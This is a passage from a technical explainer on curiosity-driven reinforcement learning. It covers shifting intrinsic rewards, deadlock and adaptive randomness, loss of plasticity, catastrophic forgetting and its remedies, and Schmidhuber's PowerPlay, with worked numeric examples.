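Vanilla Curiosity is close to Schmidhuber's 1990 design, while Disagreement, MAX and CIG estimate information gain, as the 1995 agent did with its counts. The best of those three beats Vanilla Curiosity, which uses prediction error, by only about two percentage points, and the more elaborate CIG does worse than both. These results are not very surprising, because simulated bodies obey fixed physical laws, so a large prediction error usually means that the agent has something left to learn. The ranking would probably have been different if the tests had included a noisy TV.

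Keller and colleagues found curiosity to be the strongest family overall, especially with a world model that reconstructs observations. However, an entropy reward had the highest average gain in the table. No single reward was best everywhere, and the ranking changed with the environment, the kind of observation and how the world model learned.

The results also depended on which ability the researchers measured. They varied how long they trained a controller inside the finished world model before letting it practise in the real environment. For the walker that saw through a camera, longer training improved both its first attempts and its performance after practice. In Craftax, raising the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the first attempts but made the agent worse at learning from practice, and 500,000 updates made it worse still. The researchers suspect that the model simulates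 familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a controller trained in it for too long becomes fixed in the behaviour it has already learned.

These three tests go well beyond the model errors measured in the 1990s, but they cover only the agent's next task. Adapting to a new task also changes the weights of the agent's world model, and none of the tests measures how well the agent can still do the old tasks afterwards.

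## Why the data and the reward keep changing during training

A curious agent's controller decides what the agent does, so the data its world model sees changes as the controller learns. The controller's reward changes as the world model learns. The environment may also change, as it did when Sutton blocked one path through a maze and opened another.

The controller and the world model keep changing each other's training even if the environment stays the same. For example, an agent rewarded for prediction errors might be in a room with a lever that turns on a lamp and a keyboard with 20 keys, each of which always plays the same note. If the agent happens to press the lever first, it gets a reward and presses it again, so for a while most of its data are about the lamp. Once the model can predict the lamp, that reward disappears. The controller moves on to the keyboard, and now most of the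 data are about notes. When the model has learned all the keys, the data shift again.

Q-learning adds another source of change because its target for each update, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), includes the agent's own estimates and so changes as they improve. With a fixed reward, the target settles as the estimates approach fixed values. A curious agent's reward keeps changing, so the values its estimates should approach keep changing too.

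### Training the model first, or both at once

Unlike parallel training, the sequential training that Schmidhuber described in 1990 breaks this loop in two places. The world model first trains on randomly chosen interactions, so the controller has no influence on its data. The model's weights then stay fixed while the controller trains, so the model's learning cannot change the controller's goal.

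An agent that only avoids pain can learn with a frozen model or train the model in parallel, but a curious agent needs a model that keeps learning. If the model is frozen, learning progress is zero everywhere, so a reward for learning progress is zero too. A reward for prediction error would never fade, and the agent would settle wherever the frozen model's predictions were worst. The curious agents of the 1990s therefore had to accept the risks of parallel training.

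Schmidhuber listed imperfect models and deadlock among these risks, along with the overwriting of old knowledge. The controller's gradients run through the model, so the model's mistakes can push the controller in the wrong direction. He argued that if the model always reduced its error to zero, the controller would in the long run learn as if from a perfect model of the visible world. But he acknowledged that this assumption does not hold in general. Training can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the error worse even though much better weights exist elsewhere, and he had no solution for this. A flawed model can still be good enough, as it was for his artificial eye.

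### Deadlock and adaptive randomness

Deadlock can occur even when the model correctly predicts the result of every action the agent takes.

Suppose a robot chooses how far to open a hot-water tap. Its pain input is 0.3 when the tap is at 2, because the water is too cold. The pain would fall to 0.2 at 3 and zero at 5, but the robot has only ever tried 2. Its model predicts a pain of 0.4 at 1 and, wrongly, 0.4 at 3. According to the model, any small change would increase the pain, so the controller chooses 2 again. The model correctly predicts a pain of 0.3 there, so it has no error to learn from, and the robot keeps the tap at 2.

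Schmidhuber's remedy was adaptive randomness. The controller no longer outputs an action directly. One of its units outputs a mean μ, another outputs a spread σ, and the agent computes

action = μ + zσ

where z is a random number, usually between −2 and 2, drawn from a normal distribution. If μ is 2, σ is 1 and z happens to be 1, the robot opens the tap to 3. It feels a pain of 0.2 where the model predicted 0.4, and the model learns from the difference. After enough such surprises the model's slope at 2 points the right way, and the controller raises μ.

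The controller learns both the mean μ and the spread σ of its actions. Each action is μ plus σ times a random number z, so when the gradient points toward a larger action, the learning algorithm raises μ, and it raises σ if z was positive or lowers it if z was negative. Because the network outputs both μ and σ, the agent can learn to act randomly in one situation and predictably in another. Q-learning, by contrast, usually takes the same small share of random actions in every situation.

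This rule can reduce the randomness that could correct a faulty model. In the tap example, while the model is still wrong, it predicts more pain on both sides of 2. After an action of 3, the gradient pushes the action down, and because z was positive, σ falls. After an action of 1, the gradient pushes the action up, and because z was negative, σ also falls. The robot recovers only if the model becomes accurate before σ gets close to zero.

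The experiments don't show how often this happens. The controller that learned to act as a flip-flop had random outputs, but Schmidhuber's paper doesn't explain the unsuccessful runs or compare the results with runs without randomness. He described curiosity as a more sophisticated way to improve the model, because it gives the agent a reason to try particular actions.

### Estimates that lag behind the reward

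The proof that Q-learning finds the correct values assumes that the reward for an action in a given state always comes from the same distribution. A curiosity reward breaks this assumption by design, because it shrinks as the agent learns.

The simplest case is a single action with no future reward. Let its estimate start at zero, let the learning rate be 0.1, and let the n-th visit earn 1/n, which is roughly how the reward of Storck and colleagues shrank for a random transition. Each visit then changes the estimate as follows:

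Q ← Q + 0.1 · (1/n − Q)

| Visits so far | Estimate | Next reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.094 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The estimate is too low for the first four visits and too high from the fifth onwards, and both errors can lead to bad choices. Suppose the agent knows that another action reliably earns 0.12. After one visit to the new action, its estimate is only 0.10, so the agent goes back to the old one, although the next seven visits would all have earned more than 0.12. If a random action later brings the agent back for a second visit, the estimate rises to 0.14 and the agent stays. It then stays too long, because the reward drops below 0.12 on the ninth visit but the estimate doesn't until the sixteenth.

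Changing the learning rate doesn't solve this. With a rate of 1, the estimate always equals the latest reward, which is close to the next one here. But in a random environment, each chance outcome would erase everything the agent had learned before. The proof for Q-learning requires a shrinking learning rate. A common choice is 1/n, which makes the estimate the average of all rewards so far. An average suits a fixed reward, but it lags behind one that keeps falling. After ten visits the estimate would be 0.293, about three times the next reward, and after a hundred visits it would be about five times the next reward.

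An estimate can also become outdated while the agent is elsewhere. If the world model is a network, what it learns in one room may make the next room predictable too, which leaves no curiosity reward to earn there. The agent's estimate for that next room stays high until the agent returns or replays an old visit. In a long corridor, the estimates for all the squares leading to the room are also too high, and the correction reaches them only gradually. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) lists the persistence of outdated estimates as a general flaw of exploration bonuses. It adds that a shrinking bonus makes the agent need more data, which is especially wasteful if the same estimate includes an external reward that never changed.

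Replay worsens the problem if the agent stores old intrinsic rewards along with old experience. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, describe how William Whitney and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by storing experience without its intrinsic reward and recalculating the reward at each update. This keeps outdated rewards out of the updates, but it can't correct an estimate that no update has reached yet.

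In the PowerPlay paper, Schmidhuber made a similar diagnosis of his own earlier agents. They used standard reinforcement learning methods, which are "not guaranteed to work well" when the reward function changes over time, and which may not find the best sequence of experiments. Such methods can still work. The agent of Storck and colleagues easily beat random search in its 100-state world, even though it used Q-learning with a shrinking reward and a fixed learning rate. Its advantage was smaller early on, which Storck and colleagues attributed to the time Q-learning needs to settle on a strategy.

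*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an intrinsic reward that never fades may leave the agent with a worse solution to its original problem, so the reward should shrink. Designers can still change whether the controller is able to observe what causes the decline.

### Showing the controller what the agent has learned

In the example above, the reward seems to drift only because the agent doesn't know n, the number of visits. If n were part of the state, the rule would never change, and the tenth visit would always earn 0.1.

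Şimşek and Barto (2006) worked this out for agents in general in *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*. They considered an agent that explores now to perform a task well later. Its full state has an external part, such as its position in a maze, and an internal part, which includes its current value estimates. The ideal intrinsic reward for a step is how much that step improves the agent's policy for the task. When the state includes both parts, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward function, and its solution is the best possible way to explore.

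Nobody can solve it exactly except in tiny cases. There are so many combined states that the agent will probably never be in the same one twice. Even in the simple example, an agent visits a place for the third time only once, so a lookup table with a separate entry for "third visit" would be useless. The agent would also have to learn how to explore from the same limited experience it was supposed to collect efficiently.

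Şimşek and Barto therefore hid the internal part again and accepted a reward that drifts. They argued that the drift is slow, because one experience changes the value estimates only slightly, so an ordinary learner should keep up. Their agent kept one set of estimates for the task and another for exploring. Its intrinsic reward was the rise in the task estimates minus a small penalty per step, and the penalty helped the exploring estimates adapt faster. In a maze whose exits were worth 1, 2 or 5, it learned a good policy sooner than agents that moved at random or chose the action they had tried least often. It stayed in areas where its estimates were still improving until it had worked out the routes to the exits.

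This result, averaged over 30 trials, suggests that a drifting reward is often manageable. The argument is weaker when a model improves in jumps, as Levy and colleagues' language model did, because the reward can then change a lot from one step to the next.

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023), Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth gave the controller the missing information. They began with rewards based on counts, such as β/√N for entering a place for the N-th time, where β is a constant. In a maze, the controller received the counts for all squares along with its usual input. A neural network can generalise from one set of counts to a similar one, so the exact combination doesn't need to recur.

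One of the mazes had a goal that took 75 coordinated actions to reach, and agents without an exploration bonus never got there. Three learning algorithms came close to the best possible score, but only when the controller could see the counts. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have kept count itself, but it still did better with the counts supplied.

The comparison was less one-sided against DeRL, a rival method that trains one policy to explore and another to collect external reward. On the largest version of DeepSea, a hard exploration task, a deep Q-learning agent that was given the counts scored 0.42, while its DeRL counterpart scored 0.10. With A2C, a different learning algorithm, DeRL did better on four of the five sizes. Creus Castanyer and colleagues concluded that their method was better on the harder versions, but that conclusion depends heavily on the deep Q-learning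 results.

Counts are also an easy case. When the reward comes from a world model's errors or progress, the missing information is the model's weights, which may number in the millions. Griesbach and D'Eramo tried using a summary of a network instead of its weights. Their exploring policy earns reward where a second network's value estimates are wrong, so its reward changes whenever that network learns. They feed the second network 16 test inputs and pass its 16 outputs to the exploring policy's value network as a summary of what the second network has learned so far. Training also adjusts the test inputs to make the summary more useful.

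The benefit was modest. With SAC as the base algorithm, the full method did best on average, and leaving out the fingerprint made it somewhat worse. With TD3, the full method was not the best version. The way the agent switches between its exploring policy and its ordinary one helped more than the fingerprint did.

Elmoznino and colleagues avoided the problem in another way. The weights of their sequence model stay fixed, and their controller receives the same history as the model, so the controller can see everything that determines the reward. The model still learns during an episode, but the rule that turns a history into a reward never changes.

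Because the model is trained on random actions, it is less reliable on data from a skilled controller. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest training the model and controller together, but warn that the reward would then change during training, which might make learning unstable. Their model can also take in only a limited amount of history, and it learns less from each addition as the history grows. A long-lived agent might therefore need to update the model's weights occasionally anyway.

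### Networks that stop learning

All these remedies work only if the networks can still learn once they get the right information. Networks sometimes lose this ability after long training on changing data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the network may still do its old tasks well but has become bad at learning new ones.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect in image classification and reinforcement learning. As standard networks were trained on one new task after another, they gradually got worse at learning them, until they did no better than a shallow network. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), used thousands of image tasks in a row. It also noted that reinforcement learning always involves continual learning, because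 the agent's policy keeps changing.

In the reinforcement learning test Slippery Ant, a simulated robot walks on ground whose friction changes every two million steps. A standard agent's performance eventually collapsed. A mild penalty on large weights prevented this, and the agent did better still with continual backpropagation, which gives new random values to a few weights that the network hardly uses.

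Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) describes two traps that ordinary gradient descent cannot escape. In one, a unit's output gets stuck at the same value for every input, so small changes to its weights have no effect and training does not adjust them. In the other, two units have become copies of each other. They receive identical updates, so they stay identical, and the network has in effect lost a unit.

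*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the problem in reinforcement learning to shifting data and to targets that contain the agent's own estimates. In its analysis, different training examples come to change the weights in the same few directions, and the changes get smaller as training goes on. Its remedy restores the size of the updates by adjusting how much stored experiences count in training. This improved learning on several tasks, including difficult ones with a simulated humanoid.

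A third explanation involves the spread σ of 1990. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO, a widely used method. Its robot controllers also draw their actions from a normal distribution with a learned spread, which often collapses during training. Once the spread is narrow, a tiny shift of the mean makes a given action far more or less probable, so updates become harder to control. Grieco and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpest curvature of the objective at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, they grow about 10 and 100 times larger, and update steps that used to be safe can badly damage the policy.

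They then repeated the Slippery Ant test with 100 runs per method and recorded σ, which the earlier study had not reported. The two methods that prevented the collapse also kept σ from shrinking as far. When they made a standard agent follow the σ values of the agent with the weight penalty, the two performed about equally well. Smaller learning steps by themselves prevented the collapse, but the agent got stuck at a reward of about 2,000, half what the better methods achieved.

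The ranking of the remedies also changed. Without random actions in the final evaluation, the agent with continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than the one with only the weight penalty. Part of its earlier advantage had apparently come from how randomly each agent acted during the test.

Grieco and colleagues write that σ alone can explain why these remedies work. That is a reasonable conclusion for Slippery Ant, but σ can't explain every loss of plasticity, because the image classifiers of Dohare and colleagues also lost plasticity and have no σ.

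In a more practical test, the researchers trained a robot arm in simulation to reach target positions, then locked its base joint and let it continue learning. Agents whose σ was reset to its starting value of 1 adapted within about 100 rounds of training, much sooner than those that kept a small σ. On the real arm, the reset policy averaged 0.045 over 50 targets, while the others scored about −0.01. The simulated results are stronger evidence because each curve comes from 30 runs, whereas the real test used only one trained policy per method.

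If σ collapsed, a curious agent would stop trying the alternatives that could correct its world model, as in the tap example. Its controller would also be slow to adapt when the reward moved elsewhere. Grieco and colleagues tested only this slow adaptation, in agents that learned from external reward.

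## Why curious agents forget what they have learned

In his 1990 paper on non-Markovian environments, Schmidhuber devoted one sentence to forgetting, under the heading "Instabilities". He wrote that if the controller's activity pushes the world model into a new part of the environment, the "weights responsible for the old well-modeled sub-domain become over-written". This could happen whatever the agent was rewarded for. None of the paper's experiments tested whether the model forgot anything.

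Psychologists had just documented the effect in networks that only had to memorise. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on 17 sums involving the number 1, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on 17 sums involving the number 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within five rounds of the new training, the share of correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero.

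Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, also found that networks rapidly lost well-learned information. He reported that as the networks learned more, they didn't steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones, and sometimes got worse. That is a bad sign for curious agents, which need to recognise what they have already learned. Schmidhuber's paper, which cites neither study, added the case of a learner whose own actions change its training data.

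### How the order of the data causes the loss

A model with two weights can show the effect. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. In case A the inputs are (1, 1) and the correct output is 1. In case B the inputs are (1, 0) and the correct output is 0. Both weights start at zero, and the model trains on one case until its error on that case is zero, then moves to the other.

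| Latest training | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 0.25 |
| B again | (0, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0 |

After the first round of B, the model has lost half of what it had learned about A. The weights (0, 1) fit both cases perfectly, so the loss came from the order of the data, not from a lack of capacity. If training keeps alternating between A and B, the error on A halves every round and the weights approach (0, 1). *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result, in which a learner forgets earlier tasks even though one solution would separate the examples of all of them.

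The damage depends on how much the inputs overlap. A training step on B changes the output for A in proportion to 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If B's inputs were (1, −1), this sum would be zero and training on B would not change the output for A. A lookup table has no overlap. In networks, French reduced the overlap by sharpening the internal activity, so that only a few units responded strongly to each pattern. This reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns, but such sparse codes tend to generalise less well to new examples.

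### Boredom ends rehearsal

McCloskey and Cohen decided when their network would switch to new sums, but a curious agent switches on its own as soon as it has mastered something. Once it has left the lever for the keyboard, it collects no more examples of the lamp, and training on the keyboard changes the weights that both tasks share, so its error for the lamp rises. If the agent's reward is prediction error, pressing the lever now earns reward again, so the agent can return, relearn the lamp until the reward fades, and leave again.

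Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, measured how such a reward recovers. They used random network distillation, which rewards an agent for unfamiliar observations. Their agent moved at random through a grid of 100 cells, each with its own fixed list of 32 numbers. It began in the centre and could not return there until the next episode. With episodes of 200 steps, the reward for the starting cell kept falling, because the agent saw it again at every restart. The reward rose when there were no restarts, and also when each episode was ten steps longer than the last, as roughly happens when an agent gets better at surviving.

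The same thing happened in the Atari game *James Bond*, where the player can move in only one direction. The reward for the opening image, which is the same in every game, increased during training. Random network distillation averaged 2,946 points, while the same learning method without curiosity averaged 3,061.

Hwang and colleagues tested how much harm this can do by making an agent forget at a controlled rate. The agent had to cross six rooms and received a bonus for rarely seen observations. At every iteration, they multiplied all its visit counts by a constant γ. With γ = 1 (no forgetting), it reached a score of 0.6. With γ = 0.9995 it did worse, and with γ = 0.999 it scored almost nothing. They describe the last case as 0.1% forgetting, but that is the loss per iteration, and it compounds so that an old count halves in about 700 iterations. These counts all shrank at the same rate,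 whereas a network forgets unevenly, depending on overlap.

*Never Forget* (2019) attributed a curious agent's drop in performance in the shooting game *ViZDoom* to forgetting. The drop is weaker evidence of forgetting, since a score can fall for other reasons, such as the network having stopped learning.

### Can learning progress pay for relearning?

An agent rewarded for learning progress can also be rewarded for relearning what it forgot, depending on how forgetting affects the reward.

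The single-weight model from earlier has to output 2 when the input is 1 (case A) and 3 when the input is 3 (case B). A needs a weight of 2 and B needs a weight of 1, so the model can't get both right. Each return to A lowers the error on A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on B from 0 to 3. Each return to B reverses both changes. The table gives the undiscounted reward for alternating between A and B in the third round.

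| What the reward measures | Visit to A | Visit to B | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on the current case | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Improvement on a fixed list with each case once | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Improvement on the whole history, with every visit included | −3 | 6 | 3 |

With the reward in the top row, the agent collects 4 per round forever, even though its model never improves. A fixed list removes this incentive because the total error is the same at the end of each round as at the start.

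The bottom row is more surprising. Schmidhuber's compression reward and the cumulative reward of Bhaskara and Wang both use the whole history, so the agent loses reward when it forgets. But every visit adds another copy of the case to that history. The new copy enters with its full error, training removes the error, and the agent's net reward is still positive. Bhaskara and Wang's formula, the error at each visit minus the error at the end, gives the same result, (1 − 1) + (3 − 0) = 3 per round. A better compressor could avoid this by recognising the repeats and storing them compactly.

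In the two-weight model, where one solution fits both cases, the rewards shrink toward zero. Under the simplest reward, the agent earns 1 for learning A, then 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 3. Two thirds of this comes from repairs, but they bring the weights to (0, 1), so the cycle works as an inefficient form of rehearsal. The agent gets stuck in it if the model is too small to fit everything it encounters, and the cycle can't help if the agent has no way to return to earlier cases.

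How much forgetting matters also depends on how long relearning takes. French reports that networks that seem to have forgotten everything can often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases of deeper loss.

Schmidhuber's 1991 agent would behave differently, because its reward was the fall in the error that its confidence module predicted. Suppose this module is a table, its entry for the lamp has fallen to 0.02, and the actual error has since risen to 0.5. When the agent returns, the entry moves a fifth of the way towards the actual error, to 0.116, so the agent receives a reward of −0.096. Relearning only makes up for this loss as the entry falls again, so it brings no net reward. Because the loss comes first, Q-learning may steer the agent away from what it has forgotten. If the module is a network, its predicted error for the lamp can rise while the agent is elsewhere, and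 relearning can then bring a net reward.

These are calculations about the rewards, and there is little experimental evidence. Hwang and colleagues measured a reward that recovers, but it was a reward for novelty rather than learning progress. Bhaskara and Wang argue that both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards let old knowledge decay, but their main measure is an average error over 450 learnable cells, which can't show whether the model forgot and relearned individual cells.

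### Lost knowledge, lost skills and lost routes

An agent loses knowledge when its model's predictions about the lamp get worse. It can also lose a skill while its model stays accurate, because the controller has its own weights. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) argues that an agent rewarded for novelty over its whole training may explore everything yet become a "specialist" that can perform only the skill it learned last. Such an agent would fail at a task that requires several skills in one game. The paper proposes resetting the novelty count for each game, so that the agent has to keep using its old skills to collect the reward. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a measured result.

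An agent can also lose the way back to a promising place. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues called this detachment in their work on Go-Explore, an exploration method they published between 2019 and 2021. For example, an agent might start between two long corridors, explore half of the left one, then turn right on the next trip and stay on that side for a long time. The far half of the left corridor is still unexplored, but the agent has already used up the reward along the near half, so no reward leads it back. By then the controller may also have forgotten the route.

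Detachment can happen even if the agent remembers every visit perfectly, so improving the model's memory won't prevent it. Go-Explore instead stores promising states and returns to one before exploring further. The first version usually did this by resetting the simulator, which is impossible for a robot in a real building. The later work also trained a controller to return to stored states.

The 1990s agents were not all equally forgetful. The agent of Storck and colleagues kept its counts in a lookup table, so later learning could not overwrite them. Its Q-learning values were also in a table, but they shrank as the reward faded, so the agent could still abandon a route. Storck and colleagues left replacing this second table with a network to future work. With a network, later learning could have overwritten the controller's routes, but not the counts.

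In the PowerPlay paper, Schmidhuber contrasted the new system, which by design can't forget skills, with his curious agents of the 1990s as a group. None of those agents was guaranteed to keep a skill, and even the success-story algorithm could discard one that no longer earned reward. But the 1995 agent didn't forget in the sense of overwriting what a model has learned.

### Replay, protected weights and separate modules

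The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored experience into the new training data. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) tested it on Plan2Explore, a curious agent with a learned world model. The researchers put an object into the agent's environment after 500,000 steps and removed it after 1.5 million. The world model's error on test episodes with the object did not rise afterwards. When they erased the stored experience as they removed the object, the error became much worse. This is good evidence that replay preserved the knowledge.

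Replay needs storage and extra training, and old records can mislead a model when the environment has changed. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that privacy rules may forbid a robot to keep recordings from people's homes. Their method, DRAGO, therefore generates synthetic examples instead of storing old data. A generative network produces states and actions like those of earlier tasks, and a frozen copy of the old world model predicts the results. The current model trains on these examples along with new experience.

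DRAGO also rewards relearning on purpose. If e_old is the frozen model's error at some place and e_new is the current model's error, the intrinsic reward simplifies to

1/(1 + e_old) − α/(1 + e_new)

With α = 1, a place that the old model predicted perfectly and the new model predicts with an error of 1 gives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The place gives no reward once the new model predicts it as well as the old one did, and places where both models are equally wrong give none either. A second controller pursues this reward while the main one works on the current task.

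In a grid of four rooms, ordinary training left the world model accurate only around the latest task, while DRAGO kept it accurate across most of the earlier rooms. After 20 episodes on each of eight new movement tasks, DRAGO had the best average score on six. The researchers chose all the tasks and told the agent when each one began, which made its problem easier than that of a curious agent that drifts between activities. The generative network also has to learn from its own output, and Sun and colleagues expect its memory to become "blurry" as tasks accumulate.

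In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced another approach, elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to it accordingly. It needs no stored examples, but it is crude because it assesses each weight separately. In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to case A. If the penalty is as strong as the training signal from case B, the weights end at (0.25, 0.5), with an error of 0.25 on both cases. The ideal solution lowers one weight and raises the other by the same amount. To find it, the method would have to record how every pair of weights works together, which means about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a network with seven billion weights.

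Hwang and colleagues gave their agent separate curiosity modules. When the prediction error jumps to more than ten times its running average, the agent stores its current module and starts a new one. It brings an old module back when the scene looks almost the same as the one where it stored that module. In *James Bond*, the average score rose from 2,946 to 13,073, and in *Frostbite* from 2,282 to 9,392. But a new module can't use what the others learned. The agent also needs to split its experience in sensible places. In *Wizard of Wor* it filled all 800 slots and scored slightly lower than with a single module, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored nothing, compared with 210.

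### Reinforcement learning and forgetting in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements of forgetting mostly come from large pretrained models that learn tasks chosen by researchers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. They trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods reached equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

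Their explanation is that a model trained on its own answers changes less. Suppose the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and any even digit counts as correct for an even image. For one such image, the model gives probabilities of 0.4 to "4", 0.1 to "2" and 0.5 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by doubling the probabilities of the two correct answers, to 0.8 and 0.2. The Kullback-Leibler distance from the old probabilities to the new ones is then ln 2, or 0.69. Training the model to label every even image "2" gives the same accuracy but a distance of ln 10, or 2.30.

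In a small network trained on this task, the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. (Shenfeld and colleagues measured the distance in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting slightly better.) In the language models, it accounted for 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the learning algorithm, at least in the small network.

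*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a language model with three billion weights. Reinforcement learning left more of these circuits intact, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The amount of change in the circuits did not fully predict what the model forgot.

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models learned one task after another, with no access to earlier tasks. They were trained with reinforcement learning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. On three sets of tasks, forgetting was between −2.4 and 1.0 percentage points, where a negative value means that performance on old tasks improved. The researchers then removed one component of the method at a time and repeated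 the test on one of the sets.

| Version | Average success at the end | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 13.1% | 11.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough. The small network's 11.4-point drop looks mild only because its success rate had already fallen from 67% to 13%, leaving little to lose. In the last two versions, training seems to have failed altogether, so forgetting is only part of what went wrong.

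Hu and colleagues suggest that large models have many directions in which their weights can change without affecting old abilities. Training on a new task interfered less with earlier knowledge in the large model, which scored 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, than in the small one, which scored 0.16. French's 1999 review described an earlier hint of this. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington had found that interference disappeared if they first trained a network on random samples from a well-structured domain.

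The classic remedies for forgetting helped little in these robot models. On the same set of tasks, elastic weight consolidation reduced average success from 81% to 66%, because it held back new learning. Replay reached 80% but needed expert demonstrations. Separate weights for each task also reached 80% and prevented forgetting entirely, but learning one task then didn't help with the others.

*TSRL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, still treats forgetting as a practical concern in reinforcement learning. The method adds supervised examples only in situations that are hard for the agent, to get the benefit of expert guidance with less forgetting.

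The curious agents of the 1990s had neither a large pretrained network nor frozen weights to protect them against forgetting. Reinforcement learning trained only their controllers. Their world models learned by supervised training on correct answers from the environment, which could be far from anything the models would have predicted. The world models therefore didn't get whatever protection comes from training on a model's own answers.

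## PowerPlay: inventing new tasks while re-checking old skills

In 2011, Schmidhuber published PowerPlay, a design that trains a problem solver on tasks the system invents. The solver can be a neural network or an ordinary computer program. PowerPlay tries out each change on a copy of the solver and rejects any change that breaks an old skill. Unlike his curious agents of the 1990s, Schmidhuber wrote, PowerPlay "cannot forget previously learned skills". This is true by construction for the basic version, but how useful it is depends on what counts as a skill and how much computation the checks take.

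### How a task enters the repertoire

A PowerPlay task consists of an input that tells the solver which task it faces, a test of whether it has succeeded, and usually limits on time and storage. The solver might have to give an image a certain label, or move a robot arm to a target without bumping into anything. In each round, a search algorithm tries out many candidate programs, and each candidate has three jobs:

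1. Task invention: it proposes a new task.
2. Solver modification: it computes a changed copy of the current solver.
3. Correctness demonstration: it tries to show that the current solver fails the new task, while the changed copy solves it and every earlier task.

PowerPlay accepts the first candidate that does all three. It then makes the changed copy the current solver, adds the new task to the repertoire, and begins the next round. Schmidhuber's condition requires the solver to keep its ability on every earlier task, related or not. An outside summary, *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), describes a weaker condition that covers "all previous related tasks".

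A new task can also be an old one with a tighter limit, such as reaching the same target in half the time. Designers can require a minimum improvement so that PowerPlay doesn't spend many rounds removing one step at a time.

PowerPlay's search order favours tasks that have short descriptions and are quick to solve and check. In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) wrote candidates as strings of bits and ran the search in phases. In phase m, a candidate of L bits gets 2^(m−L) steps, which include the checks on old skills. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit candidate gets 128 steps and a 10-bit candidate gets one. Each new phase doubles these limits, so a 20-bit candidate that needs 1,000 steps cannot finish until phase 30.

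In theory, this kind of search takes only a constant factor longer than running the right candidate directly, but for a 20-bit candidate that factor is about 2²⁰, or a million. Shortening the candidate by one bit halves the factor, and Schmidhuber hopes that later candidates can be short because they reuse stored code.

The basic version has no intrinsic reward for a controller to maximise, so it avoids value estimates that lag behind a shrinking reward. However, it never plans ahead. It takes whichever task it can add soonest, even if one that took longer to add would have made many more tasks possible.

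### A run with three weights

The small model that forgot half of case A can show how the checks work, with a constant b added to it. The solver's output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and all three weights start at zero. Each task gives two inputs and the output that the solver must produce.

| Candidate | New task | Proposed weights (w₁, w₂, b) | Current solver's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) → 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | Accepted as task 1 |
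| 2 | (1, 0) → 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | Rejected, because task 1 would now give 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) → 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | Accepted as task 2 |
| 4 | (2, 3) → 3 | None needed | 3 | Rejected, because the solver can already do it |
| 5 | (0, 1) → 2 | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | Accepted as task 3 |

Candidate 2 solves its own task perfectly, so ordinary training on that task alone might well have stopped there. PowerPlay rejects the candidate and keeps searching until it finds weights that fit both tasks.

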